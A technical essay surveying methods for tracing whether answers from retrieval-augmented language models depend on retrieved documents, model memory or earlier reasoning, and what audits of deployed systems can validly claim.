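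Keeping only the top documents breaks the path. Suppose a system keeps one document. Document A names Stockholm as the capital of Sweden and scores 0.82, while document B names Milan and scores 0.80. A researcher changes something inside the retriever that raises B's score:

| Increase in B's score | Score of A | Score of B | Document kept | P(Stockholm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.80 | A | 0.90 |
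| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.81 | A | 0.90 |
| 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.83 | B | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | B | 0.10 |

Raising the score by 0.01 doesn't change the answer, but raising it by 0.03 reverses it. The gradient, which measures how fast the answer changes as the score changes, is therefore zero everywhere except at the tie, where it is undefined. He, Bai and colleagues (2025) call this the broken gradient problem in *CLaRa*.

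### Gradients stop, but interventions can cross

Gradient-based attribution works backwards from the answer, multiplying the rates of change at each step. If one of those rates is zero, so is the product. In the example, it would assign every part of the retriever an effect of zero, even though the choice of document determines the answer.

Causal interventions can trace effects across the retriever because they compare two complete runs and need no gradient. A researcher can patch a state in the retriever, recompute the scores, and have the generator answer from whichever documents now rank highest. The researcher only needs to be able to rerun retrieval on the same collection.

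The cut-off makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose two attention heads in the retriever each add 0.015 to A's score. Removing either one leaves A at 0.805, still ahead of B, so the answer stays the same. Removing both lowers A to 0.79, and the answer changes. Neither head responded to the loss of the other, even though the pattern of answers looks like one head backing up the other. Researchers should therefore record the score gap between the last document kept and the first one discarded, as well as the answer. They also need many questions, because a patch that moves a score by 0.015 will change the selection only where the gap is smaller than that.

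### What joint training provides

Some developers train the retriever and generator together, which might seem to repair the broken path. The first RAG system did this by summing over the documents it kept. In the version that uses one document for the whole answer, Lewis and colleagues write the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ as

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

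Here $p_\eta(z \mid x)$ is the weight of document $z$, computed from its retrieval score, and $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that the generator gives the answer $y$ after reading $z$. The scores now affect the answer through the weights as well as through document selection, so gradients can reach the retriever's question encoder.

If the weights are a softmax over the $k$ documents, the gradient for the score $s_i$ of document $z_i$ is

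$$\frac{\partial p(y \mid x)}{\partial s_i} = p_\eta(z_i \mid x)\,\big[p_\theta(y \mid x, z_i) - p(y \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose the system keeps two documents with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the generator gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 with the first and 0.10 with the second. The overall probability is 0.58, and its gradients with respect to the documents' scores are 0.192 and −0.192. Training therefore raises the first document's score and lowers the second's. A third document just below the cut-off has a gradient of zero, even if the generator would have given the right answer a probability of 1 with it. If the system keeps only one document, its weight is always 1, so the gradient through the weights is also zero.

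Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, make the general point that this gradient trains a system to weight the documents it has already selected, not to choose which ones to select. Training can still change the selection. Lewis and colleagues kept the document vectors fixed but trained the question encoder, so other documents could enter the top $k$ as the question's vector moved. At any one moment, though, the gradient measures only how the answer would respond to slightly different weights on the same documents.

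*Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used a different kind of joint training. It compared four ways of using the language model to score retrieved documents, with the retriever trained to match the scores. One uses the attention each document receives. Another removes each document in turn and measures how much less likely the right answer becomes. All four treat the language model's scores as fixed when updating the retriever, so no gradient runs from the answer through the text.

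Like any deletion test, the removal method is weak when the language model remembers the answer, because the retriever then learns little about which document contained it. Although ATLAS's retriever and language model were trained jointly, Farahani and Johansson's tracing results apply only to the language model, so they don't explain why ATLAS retrieved a particular passage.

Newer training methods do send a signal about the selection itself. Gong and colleagues sample sets of documents at random, favouring those with high scores, and make a set more likely if it led to a better prediction. The signal is noisy, so they scale it down, and a partial weight worked best in their experiments. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that earlier estimates of the training gradient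 are biased or noisy.

He and colleagues use a straight-through estimator. Their system makes the usual hard choice when it answers, but in training it computes the gradient as if the choice had been a smooth softmax:

$$Z = Z_{\text{hard}} + \big(Z_{\text{soft}} - \text{SG}(Z_{\text{soft}})\big)$$

$Z$ holds the selection weights, and SG (stop-gradient) marks a value that training treats as a constant. The two soft terms cancel when the system answers, leaving only the hard choice, but one of them still contributes a gradient during training. The generator also receives compressed document vectors instead of text, so it doesn't have to process the documents from scratch.

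In the Stockholm example, the straight-through method would assign B's score a nonzero gradient, although raising the score by 0.01 changes nothing. This gradient is useful for training because it points towards a swap that might help. But it can mislead as attribution because it comes from a smoother system than the one that produced the answer. Measuring how the selection affected the answer requires swapping the documents and rerunning the generator.

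### Splitting an effect between retriever and generator

To find out how much of an effect passes through the retriever, a researcher can change the question twice. The first time, the generator receives the new question with the old documents. The second time, retrieval reruns and the generator receives whatever the new question brings up. If $Y(q, D)$ is the outcome for question $q$ and documents $D$, the total effect of changing $q$ to $q'$ splits into two parts:

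$$\underbrace{Y(q', D_q) - Y(q, D_q)}_{\text{documents held fixed}} + \underbrace{Y(q', D_{q'}) - Y(q', D_q)}_{\text{added by rerunning retrieval}}$$

Suppose a user shortens "Who plays Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight?" to "Who plays Joker in Batman?", and the retriever now returns a passage about the 1989 film, in which Jack Nicholson played the part. These invented numbers give the log-odds of "Heath Ledger" against all other answers:

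| Question the generator reads | Documents for the original question | Documents for the short question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1 |
| Short | 3 | −2 |

The total effect is a drop of 6 in the log-odds. Changing the question first lowers them by 1, and rerunning retrieval then lowers them by another 5. If the researcher changes the documents first, the documents account for a drop of 3 and the question for the other 3. The split depends on the order because the original question names the film, which reduces the wrong passage's effect on the generator. A study should run all four combinations of question and documents and report both splits.

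Rewording a question can also change what the generator recalls. Running both versions without documents measures this change, although its size may differ when the prompt includes documents.

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) measured most of these parts in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*. They altered questions in five ways: adding redundant text, making the tone formal, introducing ambiguity, and misspelling 10% or 25% of the words. They tested four retrievers and three generators, separately and in all 12 combinations. Each generator answered without documents, with only correct documents, and with the documents its retriever found. Typos badly hurt the generators' answers from memory, but correct documents mostly made up for the loss.

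They correlated each component's change in performance with the full system's to see which component was responsible for changes in the system. The table gives the correlations for Llama-3.1-8B with BGE Base, a retriever that compares vectors.

| Change to the question | General questions: retriever / generator | Biomedical questions: retriever / generator |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant text | 0.31 / 0.11 | 0.05 / 0.35 |
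| Formal tone | 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.04 / 0.15 |
| Ambiguity | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.33 |
| Typos in 10% of words | 0.35 / 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.04 |
| Typos in 25% of words | 0.40 / 0.03 | 0.23 / 0.12 |

The generator columns are for the runs with correct documents. On general questions from Natural Questions, the system's changes followed the retriever's more closely. On biomedical questions, they followed the generator's for everything except typos. None of the correlations is strong, and even the highest, 0.40, corresponds to only 16% of the variation. The test also fixed the documents to a correct set rather than to those the original question retrieved, so it doesn't measure the first part of the split. Perçin and colleagues show that the dominant component varies with the kind of question and the change, but not how much each component contributed to the change in any one answer.

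### Patching inside the retriever

Activation patching also works within a retriever, with the document's score as the outcome instead of the probability of an answer. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) applied it to TAS-B, a small transformer with 6 layers of 12 attention heads. TAS-B encodes the question and the document separately. It represents each text by the final vector at a marker placed before it, and the score is the dot product of the two vectors.

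One study tested whether TAS-B gives a higher score to documents that repeat a word from the question. For a question about the acceptance rate at Wellesley, the researchers added "Wellesley" to the end of a document in one run and the filler word "a" in the other, so that both versions had the same length. They then copied states from the higher-scoring run into the other and measured the normalised effect, which is the share of the score difference that each state recovered.

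Four of the 72 heads mattered most, and patching them recovered at least the full difference. The two earliest attended mainly from the added word to its other occurrences in the document. By the last two layers, the information had moved to the marker before the text. Removing the four heads clearly lowered performance. But they had almost no effect on the least relevant documents, and they didn't stand out when Chen and colleagues deleted a question word instead of adding one.

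In *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same four heads. But when they put the added word at the start of the document, three of the four had the lowest effects of all. No heads stood out for Spanish or Chinese text. The movement of information to the marker still occurred in these tests, so it is a more general result than the role of the four heads.

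They also point out that the measure's results are hard to interpret when repeating the word doesn't raise the score, because they then mix positive and negative values. Chen and colleagues had limited this problem by selecting, from about 6,800 questions, the 100 whose scores changed most. This selection gives a clear signal, but the four heads may matter less for ordinary questions.

In *MechIR*, Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025) released software for patching retrievers and tried it on 1,000 texts from standard search tests. The effect of adding question words was spread over many attention heads in a model that encodes question and document separately, but several heads responded consistently in a cross-encoder, which reads the two together. Many systems use a cross-encoder to reorder the documents a faster retriever finds, so the final selection may be easier to trace than the first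 search.

All three experiments stopped before generating an answer. A head can raise the scores of all the leading documents equally and leave the selection unchanged, or change the selection without changing the answer. To connect a change in scores to the answer, a researcher would have to rerank the documents after each patch and run the generator on the new selection.

Rescoring the documents after a patch to the question encoder takes little compute, because the patch changes only one vector. A patch to the document encoder could change the vector of every document in the collection, and ATLAS's Wikipedia index contained 37 million. Rescoring only the top few hundred documents would avoid most of that computation, but it would miss any document that the patch moves up from a lower rank.

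### Memory that acts through the search query

In many systems, the language model writes the search query instead of using the user's exact words, and it can include knowledge stored in its parameters. Suppose the question is who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and the model searches for "Heath Ledger Joker". The retriever returns a passage about Ledger, and the generator copies the name from it. Editing the name in the passage would change the answer, which correctly shows that the generator used the passage. But the system may have found that passage only because the answer was already stored in the model's parameters.

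Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, studied a common retrieval method in which a model writes a hypothetical document about a claim and the system uses it to search for real ones. They tested seven language models on three sets of claims to fact-check. Depending on the model, the claims and the method, 27.6% to 83.5% of the hypothetical documents contained at least one sentence that followed from the human-annotated evidence.

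The table shows how much of the evidence appeared in the top five results when GPT-4o-mini wrote the documents. Query2doc adds the generated text to a word-matching search, and HyDE adds it to a vector search.

| Claims and method | Claim alone, all claims | Generated text contained evidence | Generated text did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, Query2doc | 31.0% | 40.5% | 23.8% |
| FEVER, HyDE | 26.8% | 40.0% | 23.4% |
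| SciFact, Query2doc | 51.2% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| SciFact, HyDE | 55.1% | 68.4% | 50.8% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the method helps consistently only when the model reproduces the evidence. The comparison is a little unfair because the second column covers all claims, while the other two cover different subsets. Claims the model knows about may also be easier to search for without its help. Searching with the claim alone on each subset would show how much of the difference comes from the generated text.

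The same influence can be present when the query is encoded as vectors, which people can't read directly. He and colleagues translated their system's query vectors into words for a question about the nephew of Ivory Lee Brown, an American football player. The words included "NFL" and "Oklahoma", which appear in the passage with the answer but not in the question. The researchers describe this information as knowledge relevant to the reasoning. This is one example, and they didn't remove the information to test whether the system would still find the passage.

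Memory can therefore affect an answer directly, through the generator, or indirectly, by helping to find the document. A researcher could measure the indirect effect by removing from the model's query every name that isn't in the user's question, then rerunning the search with the generator unchanged. If the right document disappears from the results, the added names were necessary for finding it. Replacing the whole query with the user's question is simpler, but it also removes any improvement in the wording, so it can't isolate the effect of what the model remembered.

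In the Joker example, a test that only edits documents would show that the model relied fully on the document, and a closed-book test would show that it could answer without it. Both results would be correct, so dividing such an answer into shares from memory and retrieval makes little sense.

### Faults in a chain of searches

Agentic RAG systems search several times and use what they find to decide what to search for next. In *When Failures Propagate* (August 2026), Pothuru, Setty and Vidra planted a fault in one search (a "hop"), let the agent continue, and tested whether various methods could identify the faulty hop.

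One of Pothuru and colleagues' questions asks for the president of a country that set up a commission with Satyo Husodo's birth country. The agent first found that Husodo was born in Indonesia, then that Indonesia's partner in the commission was East Timor, and then that East Timor's president was Francisco Guterres. When the researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the results of the second search, the agent kept searching and finally replied that the president's name wasn't provided.

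They compared four methods, all of which had access to the correct answer:

- **Coverage** picks the earliest hop whose documents contain too little of the correct answer.
- **A judge**, which is another language model, reads the record of the searches and picks a hop.
- **Frozen repair** repeats the search at one hop with clean documents, keeps all the other results as they were, and checks whether the answer becomes correct.
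- **Repair with rerun** fixes one hop in the same way, then lets the agent redo everything after it.

The last two methods correspond to holding the documents fixed and letting retrieval rerun. The table shows how often each method found the right hop when the fault was a changed fact in otherwise relevant documents. It pools results from GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on two question sets and includes only cases where the final answer was wrong.

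| Method | Fault at hop 1 (91 cases) | Fault at hop 2 (51 cases) | Fault at hop 3 (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge | 43% | 49% | 57% |
| Frozen repair | 88% | 59% | Not tested |
| Repair with rerun | 92% | 14% | Not tested |

Coverage scores very well at hop 1 only because it nearly always picks that hop. In a separate experiment with more obvious faults, such as missing or irrelevant documents, it picked hop 1 in 96% of cases. In that experiment, the judge and frozen repair found only 25% to 48% of the faults at hops 2 and 3. In the table, the difference between the judge and frozen repair at hop 2 isn't statistically significant (p = 0.33).

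Repair with rerun probably does poorly at hop 2 because it tests hop 1 first and stops as soon as the answer becomes correct. Rerunning everything after hop 1 also replaces the faulty results at hop 2, since the underlying document collection is still clean. The answer then becomes correct and the method attributes the fault to hop 1, as it did in the East Timor example. Testing the hops from last to first should fix this, because the first rerun to remove the fault would then be the one that starts at the faulty hop.

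When a fact was changed, the agents still answered correctly in 71% of cases at hop 1, 70% at hop 2 and 27% at hop 3. Pothuru and colleagues emphasise that later searches can repair the damage. The model's memory could also do this, and the recovery rate doesn't distinguish the two. A closed-book run on each question would help to separate them. The study also had no control in which the agent continued without a planted fault. The models' outputs vary between runs, so some of the failures may have been unrelated to the faults.

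The planted fact appeared in a later search query in only 19 of the 301 cases with a later search. This count misses cases where a fault leads the agent to search for something else or to stop too soon. For example, "Chris Harrison" never appeared in a later query, yet the agent failed to find the president.

### Reasoning that outlasts its documents

An agent may also keep its earlier reasoning when new documents arrive. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (October 2026), Li, Shi and Li tested whether the final answer follows the earlier reasoning or the new evidence. They edited the evidence for each question to support a different answer, producing 683 pairs of original and edited evidence from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require several facts. They had each model reason from each version separately, then combined the reasoning from one version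 with the evidence from the other and asked for an answer.

They asked for the answer in two ways. In a continuation, the evidence came first and then the old reasoning, presented as the model's own thinking. In a separate call, the model received a new message containing the old reasoning and then the evidence. The table shows how often the answer followed the current evidence.

| Model | HotpotQA: continuation / separate call | MuSiQue: continuation / separate call |
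|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% / 78.0% | 11.8% / 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% / 74.2% | 9.5% / 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% / 60.1% | 10.7% / 40.7% |

Both arrangements used the same models, reasoning and evidence, so the large differences come from how the prompt presented the reasoning and evidence. For Gemma and Qwen, most of the difference came from order, since putting the evidence before the reasoning in the separate call closed 60% to 91% of the gap. Order mattered less for gpt-oss-20b.

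Deleting the reasoning would not have revealed any of this, because when reasoning and evidence agreed, having the reasoning raised accuracy by similar amounts in both arrangements, differing by at most 4.7 percentage points. How much a source improves a model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model follows that source in a conflict.

Swapping documents to separate retrieval from memory can mislead if the model's earlier reasoning is kept. Suppose a model reads that the capital is Stockholm and reasons to that answer. A researcher then changes the document to say Milan but keeps the reasoning. If the model still answers Stockholm, the researcher may attribute the answer to its memory, although it could have come from the original document through the reasoning. Deleting the documents just before the final answer can mislead in the same way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already used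 the evidence when it wrote its reasoning, so removing all the evidence before the final answer changed only 6.9% of its answers, while removing the reasoning changed 23.9%.

Memory probably affects the results of these experiments too. Models followed outdated reasoning more often when it contained the original answer than when it contained the edited one. Li and colleagues note that the difference could come from either stored knowledge or clues to the original answer left in the edited text.

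Telling a model to check its reasoning isn't enough to remove the old document's influence. When instructed to verify its reasoning against the evidence and follow the evidence if the two conflicted, Qwen3-14B followed the evidence only 12.9% of the time on HotpotQA, slightly less than without the instruction. When it reasoned again from the current evidence, with the old reasoning presented as notes that might be wrong, it followed the evidence 86.6% of the time. Experiments that swap a document in a system that reasons or searches should therefore rerun every step after the model first read the document.

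## What an audit of a deployed system can claim

An audit usually starts with one answer from a system that people already use, along with the documents it cited. The auditor may want to know any of three things, and each needs its own test:

| Question | Test | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Did this answer depend on this document? | Change the answer in that document and rerun the same question | A claim about this question with these documents |
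| Does the system usually follow its documents? | Make the same kind of edit for many questions | A rate for similar questions and edits |
| Is the cited source the one the system used? | Change the cited document, then the others, and compare | A claim about one citation |

The first and third questions can have different answers. For example, a system may copy a date from one passage but cite another that also contains it. The answer then depends on a document, but not the one it cites.

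### Why an average does not certify one answer

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed dates and other numbers in retrieved passages and asked six open models the same questions again. They counted an answer as coming from memory if the model repeated its original number. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 8.2% of the cases they could classify.

That doesn't mean any particular answer from this model is 92% likely to have come from its passages. The rate was 13.2% when the model could produce the number without documents and 2.9% when it couldn't, so the average describes neither group well. Even the group rates don't show which answers are the exceptions.

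The rate also depends on the test. Moving dates by 2 to 5 years gave 4.6%, and moving them by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%, probably because the model rejected absurd dates. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the rate from 5.4% to 12.6%. In an earlier version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles, so a heading could still contain "2016". Fixing this cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

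### Why one system does not vouch for another

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured how often 15 systems gave up a correct closed-book answer for a false one in an edited passage. One prompt told the systems to treat the documents as the primary source even if they seemed mistaken. The other let prior knowledge override them. These are the averages on TriviaQA questions:

| Systems | Documents take priority | Prior knowledge can override |
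|---|---|---|
| Seven models used through an API | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four search agents trained with reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 37.6% |

An auditor who used Llama-3-8B as a stand-in for GPT-5.6 would have estimated a rate of 38% instead of 20% with the first prompt, and 26% instead of 8% with the second. The comparison isn't exact, because each rate covers only the questions that system had answered correctly without documents.

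These rates are far below the 98% that Jeripity Venkata measured for GPT-5.5, but the studies used different models and documents. Jeripity Venkata used a single contradicting sentence, while Zhou and colleagues changed one statement in a passage whose other sentences may still have pointed to the right answer. A claim that a system "usually follows its documents" therefore means little without a description of the documents and the prompt.

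Larger models can also behave in ways that smaller ones don't. When the passages gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the date but warned that it looked like an error. Abbas and colleagues found that this model gave both the edited and the original value and objected to the source in 140 cases, about a quarter of its records. They found one such case in the 7-billion-parameter model and none in the smaller ones. An audit of the 7-billion-parameter model would have missed almost all of this behaviour. Findings about individual attention heads carry over even less well, because another model has different heads.

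### Citations to documents the system didn't use

The early evidence on unfaithful citations came from Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for RAG. When Wallat and colleagues inserted the model's own words into other documents, it cited 12% of random documents, 57% of relevant documents it hadn't cited before, and 55% of documents it was already citing for something else. The last figure is the least secure because of those existing citations.

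The prompt format may explain some of the result. Under this format, Command R+ chose documents to cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote one with citations. Separating answering from citing in this way could produce mismatches that don't occur in other systems.

Khan and Bhuyan raise a more general objection to the test. Once a passage contains the copied words, the model may cite it just because it was instructed to answer from the passages. Their Joker example could be such a case. The words "Heath Ledger plays the" were planted after a plot summary that mentioned the Joker, so the doctored passage nearly stated the answer. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked by hand how often this explanation applies.

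They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the base model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on one of the four question sets. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, and the agents had to use supplied passages instead of searching. Still, the result gives auditors no reason to treat accurate answers as evidence of faithful citations.

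Interventions inside a model provide separate evidence that citing can change largely independently of answering. van Dort and Heuss strengthened the components associated with citing in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 20%. The model then added more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, with almost no change in whether its answers were correct. They studied only one model, and because they didn't map how it produces answers, answering and citing may still share components.

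Abbas and colleagues found that the four largest models they tested attached citations to 89–100% of the answers the researchers classed as coming from memory, about the same rate as for other answers. A standard automatic check, in which a second model judges whether a passage supports a claim, was no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart.

They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is plausible in ordinary use, but their experiment doesn't test it, because the edits removed the original number from the passages. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 memory answers cited a passage containing the number it gave, whereas 96.5% of its document-based answers with citations did. Searching the cited passage for that number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checking model failed here because it missed contradictory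 numbers. In a live system with unedited passages, the number search would fail too, since the cited passage would usually contain the remembered answer.

### Attribution by removing text

Deleting text is attractive for audits because nobody has to invent a false answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use deletion to look for the sources that caused a statement, not just those that support it. They split the context into sentences, delete random subsets, and measure how probable the original answer $y$ remains. They then fit a linear model:

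$$\log\frac{p(y \mid v)}{1 - p(y \mid v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is kept and 0 if it is deleted, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's attribution score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. When malicious instructions were hidden in a document, the method ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

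Deleting passages at random can detect duplicates that deleting them one at a time misses. Suppose two passages state the answer, and the answer's log-odds are 2 if at least one is present and −3 if both are gone. Deleting only one passage doesn't change the log-odds. But in the random runs the other passage is also missing half the time, so each passage gets a weight of about 2.5.

Random deletions don't help if the model's memory alone makes the answer just as likely, because both passages then get a weight of zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect a statement learned in training to have no attributed source, but an unattributed statement may still have come from the context.

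*The Laws of Context Allocation*, which studies generative search, found that deletion is much better than text similarity at picking out the documents that contain an answer. In the test, exactly two documents in each set contained correct answers. When the other documents were about unrelated topics, text similarity picked out the right ones almost perfectly. When they were about the same topic but lacked the answer, BM25 scored 0.44 on sets of three documents, below the chance level of 0.5, while deletion scored 0.88. Deletion also found more of the answers than *ContextCite*.

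However, the test treats any document that contains an answer as one the model needed, so it can't show that deletion distinguishes documents from memory. The same study found that each document's influence shrinks as the prompt grows. The share of documents that passed the study's threshold for use fell by about 38% each time the number of documents doubled, so an auditor can't apply one threshold for "used" to prompts of different sizes.

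Abbas and colleagues compared how well such methods identify answers that come from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, *ContextCite* scored 0.51 and single deletions scored 0.54, both close to chance. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the documents scored 0.78. But that score fell to 0.65 for numbers the model could already produce unaided, so the method mostly detects what the model knows. At best, 45% of the answers it flagged as memory were flagged correctly. Like other conflict tests, the comparison also leaves out cases where document and memory agree.

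### What each level of access permits

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Check whether cited pages exist and support the answer | Whether the answer depended on them |
| Control of the documents | Edit, delete or reorder passages and rerun the generator | Which source the model used when document and memory agree |
| Open weights | Patch internal states, block attention and silence components | Whether the findings apply to other models |
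| Retriever and index | Change the question or collection and rerun the search | What happens inside a closed generator |

With text alone, an auditor can still find many bad citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked research reports from 14 models. For the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but factual accuracy was 39–77%. Deeper searches lowered accuracy without changing the other two measures much. Such checks can prove that a citation is wrong, but when a citation is correct, they can't prove that the system used the cited page to produce its answer.

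*Rent-a-RAG* (2026) uses watermarks to test whether a third-party system draws on a particular provider's documents, without access to the retrieved passages. Each audit pools 80 answers, so a positive result is evidence that the system uses the provider's collection, but it does not identify the source of any one answer.

To make any causal claim about an answer, an auditor needs at least to control the retrieved documents. Many deletion methods also need the probability the model assigns to a given text, which isn't available for the leading closed models. An auditor of such a model has to rerun each test many times and count how often each answer appears. With open weights, an auditor can test the model's memory more directly, but only if the deployed system runs those same weights.

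An auditor with access to the retriever and index can test the whole system. Deleting a passage from the index can have a different effect from deleting it from the prompt, because the next-ranked passage takes its place instead of leaving a gap. The auditor can also replace the retriever. Carragher, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models*, divided each model's accuracy with a retriever that was always wrong by its accuracy with one that was always right. The ratio was 0.32 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for a version of Qwen2 trained on the task. They treat a high ratio as a sign of memory, but guessing also raises it, and many of their questions had easily guessed answers, such as colours or yes and no.

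### What a replay requires

None of these tests can explain a past answer unless the auditor can reproduce the conditions under which the system gave it. The log should contain:

- **The query.** This includes the user's exact words, the earlier conversation, the system's instructions, and any search query the model wrote itself.
- **The ranked results.** Scores for the documents just below the cut-off show how close the system came to reading something else.
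- **The exact text.** The auditor needs the passages as the generator received them, including titles, order and any truncation. A web address isn't enough, because the page may have changed.
- **The versions.** These cover the index, the retriever and the generator, since an update to any of them can change the answer.
- **The sampling settings.** These include the temperature, the length limit and the random seed if there is one.

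A system that searches several times needs this record for every search. Pothuru and colleagues saved each search query and its results so they could restart an agent from any step. Abbas and colleagues also recorded the code version, software packages and graphics card for each run. Even so, some of their scores differed in the third decimal place between two software environments.

An audit should always start by replaying the original input unchanged. If the system no longer gives the original answer, for instance because the provider has replaced the model, the audit can describe only the current system.

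### A worked audit

Suppose a library's assistant is asked, "When did the World Health Assembly declare smallpox eradicated?" It answers 1980 and cites passage 2. The log contains five passages, and passages 2 and 4 both give the year. The auditor can edit the passages and rerun the generator but cannot see its weights or probabilities. The auditor runs each test 20 times with the logged settings, using 1983 as the false date because it is close to the true date and does not appear in the original passages. All the numbers are invented.

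| Test, in order | Answers 1980 | Answers 1983 | Neither or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged replay | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| No passages | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Passage 2 deleted | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage 2 reworded, same date | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1983 in passage 2 only | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 1983 in passage 4 only | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 1983 in both passages | 1 | 18 | 1 |

The system reproduces its answer, so the log is usable. It also gives the date without any passages. Deleting passage 2 reveals little, because either passage 4 or memory could have supplied the answer. Rewording the passage has no effect, so the later changes are probably due to the date itself.

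Changing only the cited passage (passage 2) has about the same effect as changing only the uncited one (passage 4). The auditor therefore has no evidence that passage 2 was the source, or that it mattered more. Changing both usually changes the answer, so the passages together can override the model's memory on this question.

The strongest sentence these results justify is:

> With the logged passages and settings, changing the date in both passages that state it changed the answer from 1980 to 1983 in 18 of 20 runs.

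The 95% interval for that rate is roughly 70% to 97%, and it covers only the variation between runs on this one question. The auditor can't say that the original answer came from the passages, because in the original run the passages agreed with the model's memory. To investigate that, the auditor would need open weights in order to suppress the model's recall while leaving the passages unchanged.
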